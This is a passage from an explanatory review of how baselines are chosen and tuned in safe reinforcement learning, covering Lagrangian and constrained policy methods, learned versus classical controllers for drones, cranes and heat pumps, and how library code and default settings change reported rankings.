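However, PPO-Lagrangian often earned little reward. On the hardest version of the Goal task, both algorithms stayed within the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7.0 while P3O earned 56.0. A user who cares about reward as well as safety would choose P3O there.

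The number of wins is also a crude measure. P3O won the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with its legs off the ground, but its reward was 0.1, the other methods within the limit scored 0.0, and no robot had learned to walk.

The ranking changes again if violations during training matter. Tomilin and colleagues measured these for four methods at the easiest level. P3O, the overall winner on reward, had the most violations on seven of the eight tasks. On a task in which a humanoid has to obey a speed limit, P3O's average cost during training was more than 25 above the cost limit. Stooke and colleagues designed the PID version to reduce such violations, and it had fewer than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any, an advantage that a table of final results doesn't show.

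Even the ranking on reward depended on PPO's clip value, which limits how much one update can change the policy and has nothing to do with safety. The experiments' default of 0.3 came from software tuned for ordinary walking and running tasks. With this value, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of only 26.6 on the easiest version of the Push task, while FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, earned 64.3.

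In a separate set of runs with three seeds, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip value to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian then earned a reward of 81.2 with a cost of 24.9, a higher reward than FOCOPS earned with any of the settings they tried. A paper introducing FOCOPS could have used the default clip value and honestly reported more than twice the reward of the Lagrangian baseline, but changing that one value would have reversed the result.

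### What each rival can show

An unconstrained algorithm such as PPO is a weak baseline that mainly shows whether the constraint matters. In three of the 24 cases in *CRAX*, PPO met the cost limit without being trained to, so meeting it there is not evidence that a safety method works. PPO also gives only a rough idea of how much reward a robot could earn if safety didn't matter. On the middle level of the Goal task, PPO earned 30.0 while breaking the limit, whereas FOCOPS earned 73.3 within it.

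A fixed penalty tests whether a task needs anything more than a simple method. With a weight of 1 on every task, it met the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks in *CRAX*. Researchers who tested a complicated new algorithm only on those tasks would have trouble showing that it was needed. On the hardest versions, the penalty met the limit on only two of the eight tasks, and on one of the others the cost reached 418.

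For a fair test, researchers need to tune the penalty's weight. On the four-legged robot in the original CPO experiments, a weight of 1 was too low and a weight of 5 was too high. Achiam and colleagues did not report trying 2 or 3, one of which might have worked. Still, having to search for the right weight on every new task is a reason to use a multiplier that adjusts automatically.

A tuned Lagrangian method is a stronger baseline. It is easy to add to most RL algorithms and often meets the safety limit, so a new method that beats it on neither reward nor safety has little practical value unless it offers some other advantage. Tuning should cover the multiplier's step size and general settings such as the clip value. The PID version adds only two terms to the multiplier's update, so authors who claim to reduce oscillations have little excuse for leaving it out of the comparison.

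Recent authors do use Lagrangian baselines. *SteinGate* (2026) compares a new algorithm with the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, Sauté and a similar method, CPO, and two algorithms presented as variants of CPO. The selection is broad, and the main comparison sensibly uses algorithms built on TRPO, as the new one is. But the Lagrangian baselines stayed above the cost limit for long periods, whereas those tested by Ray and colleagues and by Tomilin and colleagues mostly met it.

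A Lagrange multiplier that rises whenever the cost is above its limit should eventually bring the cost down. If it doesn't, the step size may be too small, the training too short, or the limit impossible to meet on that task. A reader would want to see the baseline's results for several step sizes before crediting the new algorithm with the difference.

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their method with the ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods. Their method estimates and corrects for disturbances that affect the cost, and tightens the limit gradually at the start of training. They report 74% fewer violations in the best case. They also prove that the PID method is a special case of theirs, so with the right settings the new method can always do at least as well. The practical question is whether it still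 does better when both methods get the same amount of tuning.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a new term to two existing Lagrangian algorithms. When the current policy seems likely to exceed its limit, the term steers training towards a nearby action with a lower predicted cost. The natural baseline is the same algorithm without the term, and the paper reports that adding it reduces violations and oscillations. Such a comparison can isolate the term's effect, but it doesn't show how the result ranks against P3O or FOCOPS.

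### When the contribution is a guarantee

Some researchers would argue, partly correctly, that a weak baseline is enough when their contribution is a proof rather than a higher score. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee that every policy during training would nearly satisfy the constraints. Lagrangian methods did not offer that guarantee, however well they performed.

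The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter. PPO-Lagrangian's good record in *CRAX* doesn't make it such a filter. The 96% refers to the average cost of finished policies, and the method exceeded its limit during training on the humanoid's speed-limit task. If a new algorithm's guarantee rules out such episodes, a simple baseline is enough to show that they occur without it.

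Besides proving a guarantee for CPO, Achiam and colleagues claimed that it generally enforced constraints better than the Lagrangian method in their experiments. That claim did not hold up on Safety Gym. Researchers who say that their method has fewer violations in practice need to compare it with a strong baseline, even if they have also proved a guarantee. They also need to show that the guarantee applies to the code they ran. The practical version of CPO, for example, uses approximations that its guarantee does not cover.

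A weak baseline also hides how much reward is lost to the guarantee. Suppose a method with a guarantee earns a reward of 50 and unconstrained PPO earns 100. The reader cannot tell how much of the 50-point gap is due to the guarantee and how much any safe policy would have to give up. If a tuned Lagrangian method earns 80 within the same cost limit, then the limit accounts for at most 20 points of the gap, and the choice of the guaranteed method accounts for at least 30.

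## Comparing a learned controller with a classical one

Researchers comparing two safe RL algorithms can give both the same network, simulator and number of training steps. A classical controller uses a formula or a model of the plant, with a few settings that an engineer usually chooses by hand, so it has no network or training steps to match. Researchers who compare it with a learned policy have to decide what equal treatment means, and several have done so in ways that favoured the learned policy.

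Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied comparisons of learned and classical controllers for quadrotors. Their main task was trajectory tracking, in which the drone must follow a moving target point while facing a given direction. They measured tracking error, not constraint violations, but the flaws they found in these comparisons also matter for safety claims, because a drone that strays further from its path is more likely to hit something beside it.

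### Two nested feedback loops

Their classical rival was the geometric controller, a standard method for quadrotors that uses two feedback loops, one inside the other. The outer loop deals with position. It computes the acceleration that the drone needs:

a = a_ref − K_p (p − p_ref) − K_v (v − v_ref) + g

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, the subscript "ref" marks the values on the planned trajectory, and g is the upward acceleration that cancels gravity. K_p and K_v are gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error.

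A quadrotor's rotors push only along the drone's vertical axis, so the drone has to tilt to move sideways. Suppose it hovers half a metre to the left of a stationary target and K_p is 6. The formula then gives 3 m/s² to the right as well as the 9.8 m/s² upwards, which requires a tilt of about 17 degrees. The inner loop compares this tilt with the drone's current orientation and computes the torques needed to correct the difference. It has two gains of its own, one for the error in orientation and one for the error in rotation speed.

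The classical controller has two loops, each with two gains along each of three axes, for a total of 12 gains. A quadrotor is about as easy to tilt forwards as sideways, so Kunapuli and colleagues used the same gains for both directions, which left eight to tune. Their RL policy, trained with PPO, had about 276,000 adjustable parameters, including those of a second network used only in training.

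The term a_ref is called feedforward because it comes from the planned trajectory, not from an error. If following a curve takes a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a controller with feedforward applies it at once. Without feedforward, the drone has to drift off the path before the controller responds, and if the position term supplies all the acceleration, the drone ends up half a metre from where it should be.

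### What only the learned controller received

RL needs a reward, so researchers train the policy directly on the quantity they later use to judge it. Engineers usually tune a geometric controller by hand until it flies well enough. *TACO* (2025), which presents a way to adjust quadrotor gains in flight, describes the usual practice as a person commanding a sudden change in position and choosing gains by a rule of thumb. If the final score depends heavily on which way the drone faces, training will have optimized the RL policy for that, but the engineer may not have tuned the geometric controller for it.

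The learned policy may have been trained on the test trajectories. Engineers, however, often tune the classical controller's gains while the drone hovers, partly because a bad setting during a fast manoeuvre could destroy the drone, and then use the same gains for every trajectory.

Some RL policies receive the next several points of the trajectory as input. The feedforward terms give a geometric controller similar information, but many researchers leave them out or replace them with an integral term.

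Kunapuli and colleagues checked 12 earlier papers for these three advantages. Five were about classical controllers and did not include an RL policy. Of the seven about RL, three had no geometric controller to compare with. In the other four, the researchers optimised the RL policy, but not the geometric controller, for the task objective.

The paper's abstract describes all three biases as widespread, but its table supports this only for the objective. Only one of the four papers, on a 2023 method called DATT, gave its RL policy practice on trajectories and full information about the path ahead while giving the geometric controller less. In the other three, neither controller had either advantage. The sample is also small, and Kunapuli and colleagues call it a partial survey.

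### What changed under equal treatment

To make the comparison fair, Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the geometric controller's eight gains automatically with Optuna, a program that uses the scores of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. They scored each trial with the same reward that they used to train the RL policy. Both controllers also received the next ten points of the trajectory, from which the geometric controller estimated the accelerations it needed.

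They then removed these advantages one at a time. The table gives the reward, out of a maximum of 15, for following smooth looping curves with a quadrotor that carries a rigid arm. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated flights.

| Controller | Tuning | Practice task | Path ahead | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Automatic | Curves | Yes | 13.792 |
| Geometric | Automatic | Hovering | Yes | 13.695 |
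| Geometric | By hand | Curves | Yes | 13.494 |
| Geometric | Automatic | Curves | No | 11.937 |
| Geometric | Automatic | Curves | Integral term instead | 11.524 |
| RL | Training | Curves | Yes | 13.621 |
| RL | Training | Curves | No | 11.559 |

Information about the path ahead made by far the largest difference. RL won by 1.7 points when only its policy had this information, but the geometric controller won by 0.2 when both had it. Hand-tuning worsened the geometric controller's result by only 0.3 points, but that put it behind RL. On a separate hovering task, the geometric controller trailed RL by 0.97 points with hand-tuned gains and by 0.20 with automatically tuned ones.

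Kunapuli and colleagues compared the best version of each controller on two vehicles, again over 1,000 flights each:

| Vehicle | Controller | Reward | Position error (m) | Error in direction (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | RL | 14.196 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
| Quadrotor | Geometric | 13.447 | 0.158 | 0.483 |
| Quadrotor with arm | RL | 13.621 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Quadrotor with arm | Geometric | 13.792 | 0.136 | 0.405 |

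The paper concludes that the geometric controller outperforms RL on reward and that this reverses earlier claims, but its results support this conclusion only for the vehicle with the arm. On the plain quadrotor, RL had the higher reward and smaller errors, and its lead was more than four times as large as the geometric controller's lead on the other vehicle. This pattern is also the opposite of the paper's prediction that the arm would hurt the geometric controller, which steers the drone's centre of mass rather than the tip of the arm.

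Kunapuli and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that the two controllers perform about equally well, fits the data better. The gaps are about 5% of the maximum reward on one vehicle and 1% on the other. With 1,000 flights, even the smaller gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in starting positions and trajectories. But they report no results from repeated training runs, and an RL policy trained with a different seed could easily score 0.2 points higher or lower.

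The two controllers also differed in timing, which the averages don't show. The RL policy corrected a large initial error faster but then settled slightly off target. The geometric controller took longer, but its error shrank to almost nothing. A researcher could therefore favour RL by using short test flights, or the geometric controller by using long ones.

The spread of the errors also matters for safety. On the plain quadrotor, the standard deviation of the position error was 0.20 m for the geometric controller and 0.05 m for RL. Since an error can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that a few flights went badly wrong, and those flights are the most likely to end in a collision.

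### Where learning wins and where it fails

RL had a clear advantage when speed mattered. Kunapuli and colleagues simulated throwing a ball that the drone with the arm had 0.8 to 2 seconds to catch. Both the RL controller and the classical one had been tuned for hovering, not catching.

| Time to catch (s) | RL, measuring the arm's tip | RL, measuring the centre of mass | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
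| 0.79 | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The geometric controller receives the state of the centre of mass rather than the tip, but this does not fully explain why it lost. An RL policy with the same limited information (middle column) still caught more than twice as many of the fastest balls. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the controller's two-loop structure, which has to turn the drone before it can move it.

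RL also performed better on an unfamiliar drone. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the plain quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust at random over a range of 20%. They also tried domain randomization, training or tuning a controller on many such variants. The best RL policy scored 13.558 and the best geometric controller 12.162, nearly twice the gap on the standard quadrotor. The geometric controller's formula contains the drone's mass and inertia, and tuning its eight gains cannot fully compensate for wrong values. But an engineer who expected such errors would probably add an integral term on top of the feedforward, or a method that estimates the mass in flight, and the comparison included neither.

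The result reversed when the training simulator was inaccurate. Kunapuli and colleagues trained an RL policy in a simple simulator, where motors respond instantly, and tested it in a more realistic one, where motors take time to change speed and have a maximum thrust. The policy's reward was 2.9 and it was off target by 0.86 m on average, while a geometric controller tuned in the same simple simulator scored 12.7. The policy had probably learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors can't follow. An RL policy trained in the realistic simulator scored 13.1, slightly better than either version of the geometric controller.

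The same learning method had either the best score of the four or by far the worst, depending on whether the training simulator included motor delay. This matters for the study's conclusions because all its experiments were in simulation. Kunapuli and colleagues expect the realistic policy to transfer to a physical drone, since other teams have succeeded with similar methods, but they did not test it on one. The RL policy may also be more sensitive than the geometric controller to whatever else their simulator leaves out.

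### When the classical controller has a good model

MPC is a more demanding baseline than a geometric controller because it plans ahead and includes the constraints in its plan. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 studies from 2009 to 2024 that compare MPC with RL on practical problems such as power grids and parking, and only five of them included real-world experiments.

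Where researchers had a known model of the plant, most found that MPC performed better than RL, though often not by much. MPC reduced costs by less than 4% in two of the studies and by 16% in a third. The studies that favoured RL often involved plants with poor models, such as a turbine in an ocean current. Reiter and colleagues point out that these studies did not test robust control, which designs a controller for a range of possible models and disturbances instead of a single best guess. Ordinary MPC is a weak baseline for such plants because it relies on the poor model.

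Other work supports the idea that the accuracy of the model often determines which controller performs better. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, describe a study of adaptive cruise control in which RL beat MPC when the model was very inaccurate and performed about the same when it was nearly correct. In another study, of a pendulum on a cart, MPC was better once the researchers had measured the plant's parameters, and RL was better when the model's error exceeded a break-even point.

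In a simulation, a researcher can give a classical controller an exact model of the system, which is an unrealistic advantage. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares controllers on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. A classical controller had an average error of 0.146 m, against 0.142 m for PPO and 0.231 m for TRPO. The classical controller needed no training, but it used the simulator's true equations of motion, which nobody has for a real vehicle.

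Schulte and colleagues also propose a test that researchers can run before they train any policy. They simulate MPC twice under the same disturbances, once with its ordinary model and once with full knowledge of every disturbance to come. Averaged over many runs, the difference is

κ = average of (1 − cost with full knowledge / cost with ordinary model).

If the ordinary controller has a cost of 100 and the fully informed one a cost of 97, κ is 0.03. Even perfect knowledge would save only 3%, so a learned controller has little to gain. If κ is large, a second step checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern or are random, since a learned controller cannot predict random noise. On several benchmarks, the test correctly identified problems where RL brought no measurable improvement, and it did so up to 21 times faster than training a policy.

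Readers could also use the test to check a paper's MPC baseline. If a paper reports a large improvement over MPC on a problem where κ is close to zero, the baseline was probably poorly tuned. Schulte and colleagues note, however, that many RL papers include no model-based controller.

Drone racing is a notable exception to MPC's good record. In a 2023 study on physical drones, RL beat MPC, mainly because it could optimise a more effective objective. This result is a reasonable objection to requiring both controllers to have the same objective. If a learned policy can optimise what the user wants and the classical controller can only follow a planned path, making both do so hides a real strength of RL. A better rule is to judge both by what the user wants and let each pursue it as well as its method allows.

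### Data and constraints

The comparisons so far provide little evidence about safety constraints. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) made it possible to test these constraints with *safe-control-gym*, the suite that Brunke and colleagues helped to build. It runs classical, learned and mixed controllers with the same constraints and disturbances. RL algorithms receive the usual states and rewards, while controllers that need a model can also access the equations of motion.

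One of the mixed controllers, GP-MPC, starts from an approximate model and uses data to learn how the plant differs from it and how uncertain that correction is. Where the uncertainty is large, it keeps further away from the constraints. Yuan and colleagues gave it a model with parameters overestimated by 150%. It reached its best performance with a tenth or less of the data that PPO and SAC (another standard RL algorithm) needed. The two RL algorithms took around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the performance GP-MPC had before any learning.

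Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this difference to GP-MPC's starting model, which was useful even though it was wrong. That advantage is fair if a model of the real plant exists, as it does for most drones. It also limits what the result shows about learning, because PPO had to learn without a starting model.

GP-MPC also needed far less data to reduce constraint violations on the cart-pole than a safe RL method, PPO with a safety layer. The safety layer is the kind of learned correction whose results varied so much between robots in Zhao and colleagues' tests. After enough training, though, GP-MPC and PPO with a safety layer violated the constraints about equally often, and both did better than plain PPO.

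The controllers' results differed on a harder quadrotor test, in which Yuan and colleagues used a path that went outside the permitted area, so no controller could both follow it and respect the constraints. GP-MPC gave up some tracking accuracy and stayed within the limits. PPO with the safety layer had trouble balancing tracking against the constraints, and ordinary MPC with the wrong model did worse than GP-MPC.

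The classical methods coped better than RL with a change in the length of the pole, but not with random noise in the motor commands. Yuan and colleagues did not search for the best hyperparameters, and they mention that larger batches of data made PPO's training more stable. Their results are better evidence about the kinds of strengths and weaknesses each method has than about the methods' exact ranking.

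Researchers can give two controllers the same plant and the same limits but still pose the safety problem differently for each. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters for a heat pump in a simulated house. The controller has to save energy while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. In a soft formulation, it receives a weighted penalty for leaving the bounds, while in a hard formulation, it has to stay inside them whenever possible. They tested both formulations with MPC and with RL, and ran 128 trials to find good hyperparameters for each RL method at every weight they used.

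The table gives some of their results. Those for the soft versions use the largest of their twelve regular penalty weights. A violation of one kelvin-hour means the temperature was one degree outside the bounds for an hour.

| Controller | Formulation | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Soft | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Soft | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| MPC | Hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
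| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | Hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |

When both controllers had the soft formulation, their energy use differed by about 2%. But a researcher could compare hard MPC with soft SAC and report that MPC uses 9% more energy. Another could compare soft MPC with hard SAC and report that RL uses 30% more. Both results would be correct, but they would provide little evidence about whether RL or MPC is the better method.

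Liebeskind and colleagues found that earlier comparisons of RL and MPC on buildings disagreed about which was better, and that each had used only one formulation per method. The choice of formulation may explain some of the disagreement, but differences in model and forecast accuracy probably explain more.

### Checking how researchers tuned the classical rival

*Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (Liu and Huang, 2025) reports that RL beat a carefully tuned PID controller and, unusually, tries to find out why. In the simulation, a drone lifts one end of a beam to roll a ball to a target position. The RL policy succeeded in all test episodes and brought the ball to rest in 1.7 seconds. With a strict speed limit, the PID controller also succeeded every time but took 2.6 seconds. With looser limits, its success rate fell to 61% and then 14%.

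Liu and Huang tuned the PID gains by hand, separately for each speed limit, and did not run an automatic search, so better gains may exist. The two controllers also received different measurements. The PID controller used three numbers, all calculated from the ball's distance to the target, while the RL policy had eight, including the beam's angle and how fast it was turning.

The researchers retrained the policy with only the three PID inputs, and it then performed worse than PID. Its success rate was 90% under the strict speed limit, 36% and 7% under the looser ones, and 2% with no limit. They conclude that RL originally outperformed PID because it had richer information, not because it found better gains or could respond in more complicated ways.

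The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion well, but it omits the obvious classical comparison, a controller that uses all eight measurements. Control engineers have long had such methods, including the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies each measurement by a calculated gain. Liu and Huang showed that RL with eight measurements beats PID with three, but not that it would beat an LQR with eight.

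Researchers can also weaken a classical baseline by leaving out a standard part. In *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, Sarhadi (2025) tested several controllers on steering a simulated underwater vehicle. A simple controller with two gains was among the best under ideal conditions. It became unstable in a harder test with noise, a disturbance, an actuator delay and rudder limits, while a learned controller that had taken several days to tune still worked.

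Sarhadi then added one more parameter to the simple controller, an anti-windup gain, which adjusts the controller's output when the rudder reaches its limit. With it, the vehicle settled on its new course in 2.8 seconds, compared with 5.6 for the learned controller. Without this gain, a paper could have reported that RL succeeded where classical control failed, even though any engineer designing this controller for a real rudder would be expected to include anti-windup.

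Sarhadi's results also show why tracking alone is a poor basis for choosing a controller. The improved simple controller reacted strongly to noise and changed its rudder command constantly. MPC with the rudder limits built in took a second longer to settle, but its total rudder movement was several hundred times smaller than the learned controller's. It also tolerated a far longer delay than either of the others before becoming unstable.

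The bias can also favor the classical controller. In *Sampling-Based MuJoCo MPC for Double-Pendulum Sway Suppression on a Shipboard Crane*, Pang, Coiffard and colleagues (2026) tested their own MPC method against PID and PPO on a physical crane mounted on a moving platform. At the fastest platform speed, the load was on average 0.11 m from its target with MPC, 0.20 m with PID and 0.43 m with PPO.

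PPO's poor result is weak evidence of what RL could do on this crane. In preliminary experiments, all the trained policies learned to switch between full speed in one direction and the other. This worked in simulation but made the real crane swing more and more, so Pang and colleagues reduced the policy's commands to a quarter of their strength. They had also trained the policy on a platform that stood still, while their MPC received a forecast of the platform's movement. They left out domain randomization for both methods to keep the comparison simple, but this probably hurt PPO more because RL users rely on it to prepare a policy for hardware.

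PID is therefore the more informative baseline in this study, and MPC beat it on position error at every speed. Pang and colleagues did not compare their method with a simpler MPC for cranes, but they acknowledge that this comparison is an important next step.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The protocol of Kunapuli and colleagues requires the learned and classical controllers to have the same objective, practice tasks and information about the path ahead. Some researchers have already adopted it. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), for example, compares PPO with two classical controllers in simulated wind. The paper also documents how much tuning each controller received and reports failures as well as averages. The RL policies did not receive wind measurements.

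Even so, equal treatment does not guarantee a strong baseline. In the same study, the geometric controller could not compensate for a steady wind. The authors left this ability out so that both classical controllers would face the wind with fixed gains. But someone who wanted to fly a drone in wind would include an integral term, which corrects for a steady push using only the controller's past errors and needs no wind sensor.

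Giving every controller the same information is not always sensible. In the heat pump study, MPC had forecasts for all of the next 24 hours, including the heat given off by people and appliances. The RL policies had forecasts for only five points in time, up to 12 hours ahead, and these left out that heat. MPC needs detailed forecasts to plan, so removing them would severely impair it. The researchers could instead have given RL the same forecasts. Until someone does, MPC's better performance on cold days may be partly due to the extra information.

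It is also unclear what an equal amount of tuning means for eight gains and a neural network. Researchers can count trials, computing time or hours of human work, and each measure gives a different answer. Readers can reasonably expect researchers to search the classical controller's settings automatically, using the score they report, until further search brings no improvement. With eight gains, this takes little computing time compared with training a policy. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) tried only twelve candidate settings for each of four classical controllers, and one controller moved from last place to first.

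Dao and colleagues also show that a simulated comparison can make MPC look better than it is by ignoring computing time. MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a trained network needs only a small, fixed amount of computation. They measured these delays and added them to the simulation, in which the drone needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. Three of four MPC versions failed to complete their flights with the delays from a desktop computer, and all four failed with those from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that a drone could carry. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations per step prevented every missed deadline.

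## Baselines coded and tuned by the authors of the rival method

Researchers who propose a new safe RL algorithm often code the older algorithms they compare it with themselves, or at least choose their settings. This is hard to avoid, because the inventors of an older algorithm have usually not tested it on the new task. But the researchers may unintentionally weaken the older algorithm, either by implementing it differently from its inventors or by searching less thoroughly for good settings than they do for their own algorithm.

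### One algorithm in different code

*Safety-Gymnasium* also introduced SafePO, a library of 16 safe RL algorithms. To check the library's code, its developers ran four of the algorithms both in SafePO and in older implementations, on four navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25. The older implementations included Safety Starter Agents, which Ray and colleagues had released with their benchmark, and the original FOCOPS code.

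The developers gave each program a single score. They averaged its reward over the ten tasks, as a share of PPO's reward, and divided this by its average cost, as a share of the cost limit. The last column of the table, calculated from the same results, shows the number of tasks on which the cost stayed within the limit.

| Algorithm | Program | Reward-to-cost ratio | Tasks within the limit (of 10) |
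|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.56 | 6 |
| CPO | Safety Starter Agents | 0.27 | 3 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.51 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 0.40 | 7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46 | 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.64 | 7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 0.41 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.52 | 6 |
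| FOCOPS | Original code | 0.39 | 6 |

In SafePO, CPO does slightly better than TRPO-Lagrangian on both measures, but in the other two libraries it does much worse on both. A researcher could therefore conclude that either algorithm is better, depending on which library they chose.

This helps explain why Achiam and colleagues reported good results for CPO and Ray and colleagues reported bad ones. In Safety Starter Agents, CPO's cost on the four navigation tasks was between 2.0 and 3.7 times the limit. In SafePO, it was between 1.1 and 1.8 times the limit, though CPO also earned less reward there. Some of the excess in Ray and colleagues' results was probably due to their code. But CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks in all three libraries, so that finding doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

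The largest differences were on the humanoid robot. The three algorithms in Safety Starter Agents earned 5–7% of PPO's reward there, while the same three in SafePO earned 71–72%. Because all three failed in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as the network or the data processing. A researcher who used the older library as a baseline for the humanoid could have reported a tenfold increase in reward without any new idea.

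SafePO's developers conclude that their library does as well as the alternatives or better. The ratio of reward to cost supports this, but their versions of the two Lagrangian methods met the cost limit less often than the older versions did. The ratio is a strange measure of success on a constrained problem, because a policy can still raise it by lowering its cost after meeting the limit. A policy with half of PPO's reward and half the permitted cost scores 1.0, while one with 90% of the reward and exactly the permitted cost scores 0.9, although the second is the better solution.

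The FOCOPS results also differ by task. On the speed-limit tasks, the original code met the cost limit every time, with a slightly higher average reward and a lower average cost than SafePO's version. On the navigation tasks, its cost was between 1.5 and 6 times the limit. Speed-limit tasks of this kind go back to the paper that introduced FOCOPS, so its inventors had presumably chosen settings that worked on them. Even the inventors' own code would have been a weak baseline on a navigation task if run with those settings unchanged.

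### Details that a paper leaves out

An algorithm's inventors usually describe its main idea and a few of its settings, but their program contains many other choices, some of which can matter more than the idea.

The best-known evidence comes from comparisons of PPO and TRPO, on which most safe RL algorithms are built. Both limit how far a single update can change the policy. TRPO explicitly constrains the difference between the old and new policies, while PPO clips the training objective so that making an action much more or less likely than before brings no further improvement in the objective. PPO usually earned more reward than TRPO, and researchers credited the clipping.

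Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO program and found nine further differences that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, rescales the observations, sets the network's initial weights using a particular random method, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training.

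They then switched four of these details on and off in all 16 combinations. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five policies on a simulated humanoid and five on a two-legged walker. The reward scaling, the starting weights and the falling learning rate all had a large effect, and PPO reached its highest reward only with all three.

To find out what the clipping contributed, Engstrom and colleagues also added the extra details to TRPO and removed them from PPO, training at least 80 policies for each estimate. Adding or removing the details changed the reward far more than switching algorithms did. The researchers concluded that the details, not the clipping, accounted for most of PPO's advantage.

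They also found that clipping does not always keep the ratio between an action's new and old probability close to 1, as it is meant to. At the start of an update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the shape of the objective. In their experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit.

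Details of this kind can cause extra trouble in safe RL, where the program has to balance reward against cost. Suppose one program divides the reward by 10 but not the cost, and another rescales neither. A Lagrange multiplier of 0.5 in the first then has the same effect as a multiplier of 5 in the second. If both use the same step size for the multiplier, the multiplier in the first will reach the required strength about ten times as fast. Two papers can therefore report the same step size but test quite different Lagrangian methods.

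### What shared libraries settle and what they leave open

If everyone used the same well-tested code, most of these differences would disappear. Several groups have built libraries for this purpose. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes dozens of safe RL algorithms. SafePO, another such library, comes from the same university.

Ji and colleagues checked their unconstrained RL algorithms against two popular general libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The table gives the average reward on six simulated robots.

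| Robot | OmniSafe: PPO | OmniSafe: TRPO | Tianshou: PPO | Tianshou: TRPO | Stable-Baselines3: PPO | Stable-Baselines3: TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 4,362 | 2,607 | 2,521 | 1,781 | 3,234 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 3,313 | 6,299 | 4,256 | 5,075 | 7,185 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 2,698 | 1,835 | 1,347 | 839 | 2,467 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 1,462 | 677 | 749 | 763 | 2,828 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 105 | 38 | 37 | 274 | 259 |
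| Walker | 3,806 | 4,100 | 3,748 | 3,373 | 3,304 | 4,228 |

No library is best throughout. PPO's reward on the Ant is more than twice as high in OmniSafe as in Stable-Baselines3, but its reward on the HalfCheetah is lower in OmniSafe than in either of the other two libraries. The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the library, since PPO beats TRPO on five of the six robots in Tianshou but loses to it on five of the six in Stable-Baselines3.

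Chance probably explains some of this, because results varied widely between runs. The settings also differed. Ji and colleagues note that the Stable-Baselines3 results use settings chosen for each robot, whereas OmniSafe uses one set for all of them. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of the code and the settings.

These algorithms have no safety constraints, but safety papers depend on them for comparison, often reporting a safe policy's reward as a share of PPO's. A safe policy that earned 2,000 on the Ant would keep 47% of PPO's reward if the authors had trained PPO in OmniSafe, but would appear to earn 12% more than PPO if they had used Stable-Baselines3.

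A shared library is still useful because authors don't have to reconstruct CPO from a paper's description, and other users can find and report mistakes. SafePO's developers compared their programs line by line with accepted open-source versions. A new method built inside the library also has the same network and data processing as its rivals, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the method. But a mistake in a popular library weakens the same baseline in every paper that uses it.

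Libraries help much less with settings. Each algorithm comes with default values that its developers chose on some collection of tasks, and many users never change them. Patterson and colleagues consider this reasonable for deciding which of two programs to install, because the defaults are part of the program, but it is a poor way to compare the algorithms themselves. In the *CRAX* experiments, a default taken from walking tasks cut PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a pushing task by two thirds.

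*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured how much default settings can lower an algorithm's performance. The study covered offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded data instead of acting for itself. Scores were scaled so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and the policy that produced the data gets 1. Across 25 tasks, six algorithms scored 0.47 with the defaults of a widely used library and 0.93 after tuning for each task. The study did not include safety constraints, but safe RL algorithms also have a multiplier or penalty to set, and there is no obvious reason why they would be less sensitive to tuning.

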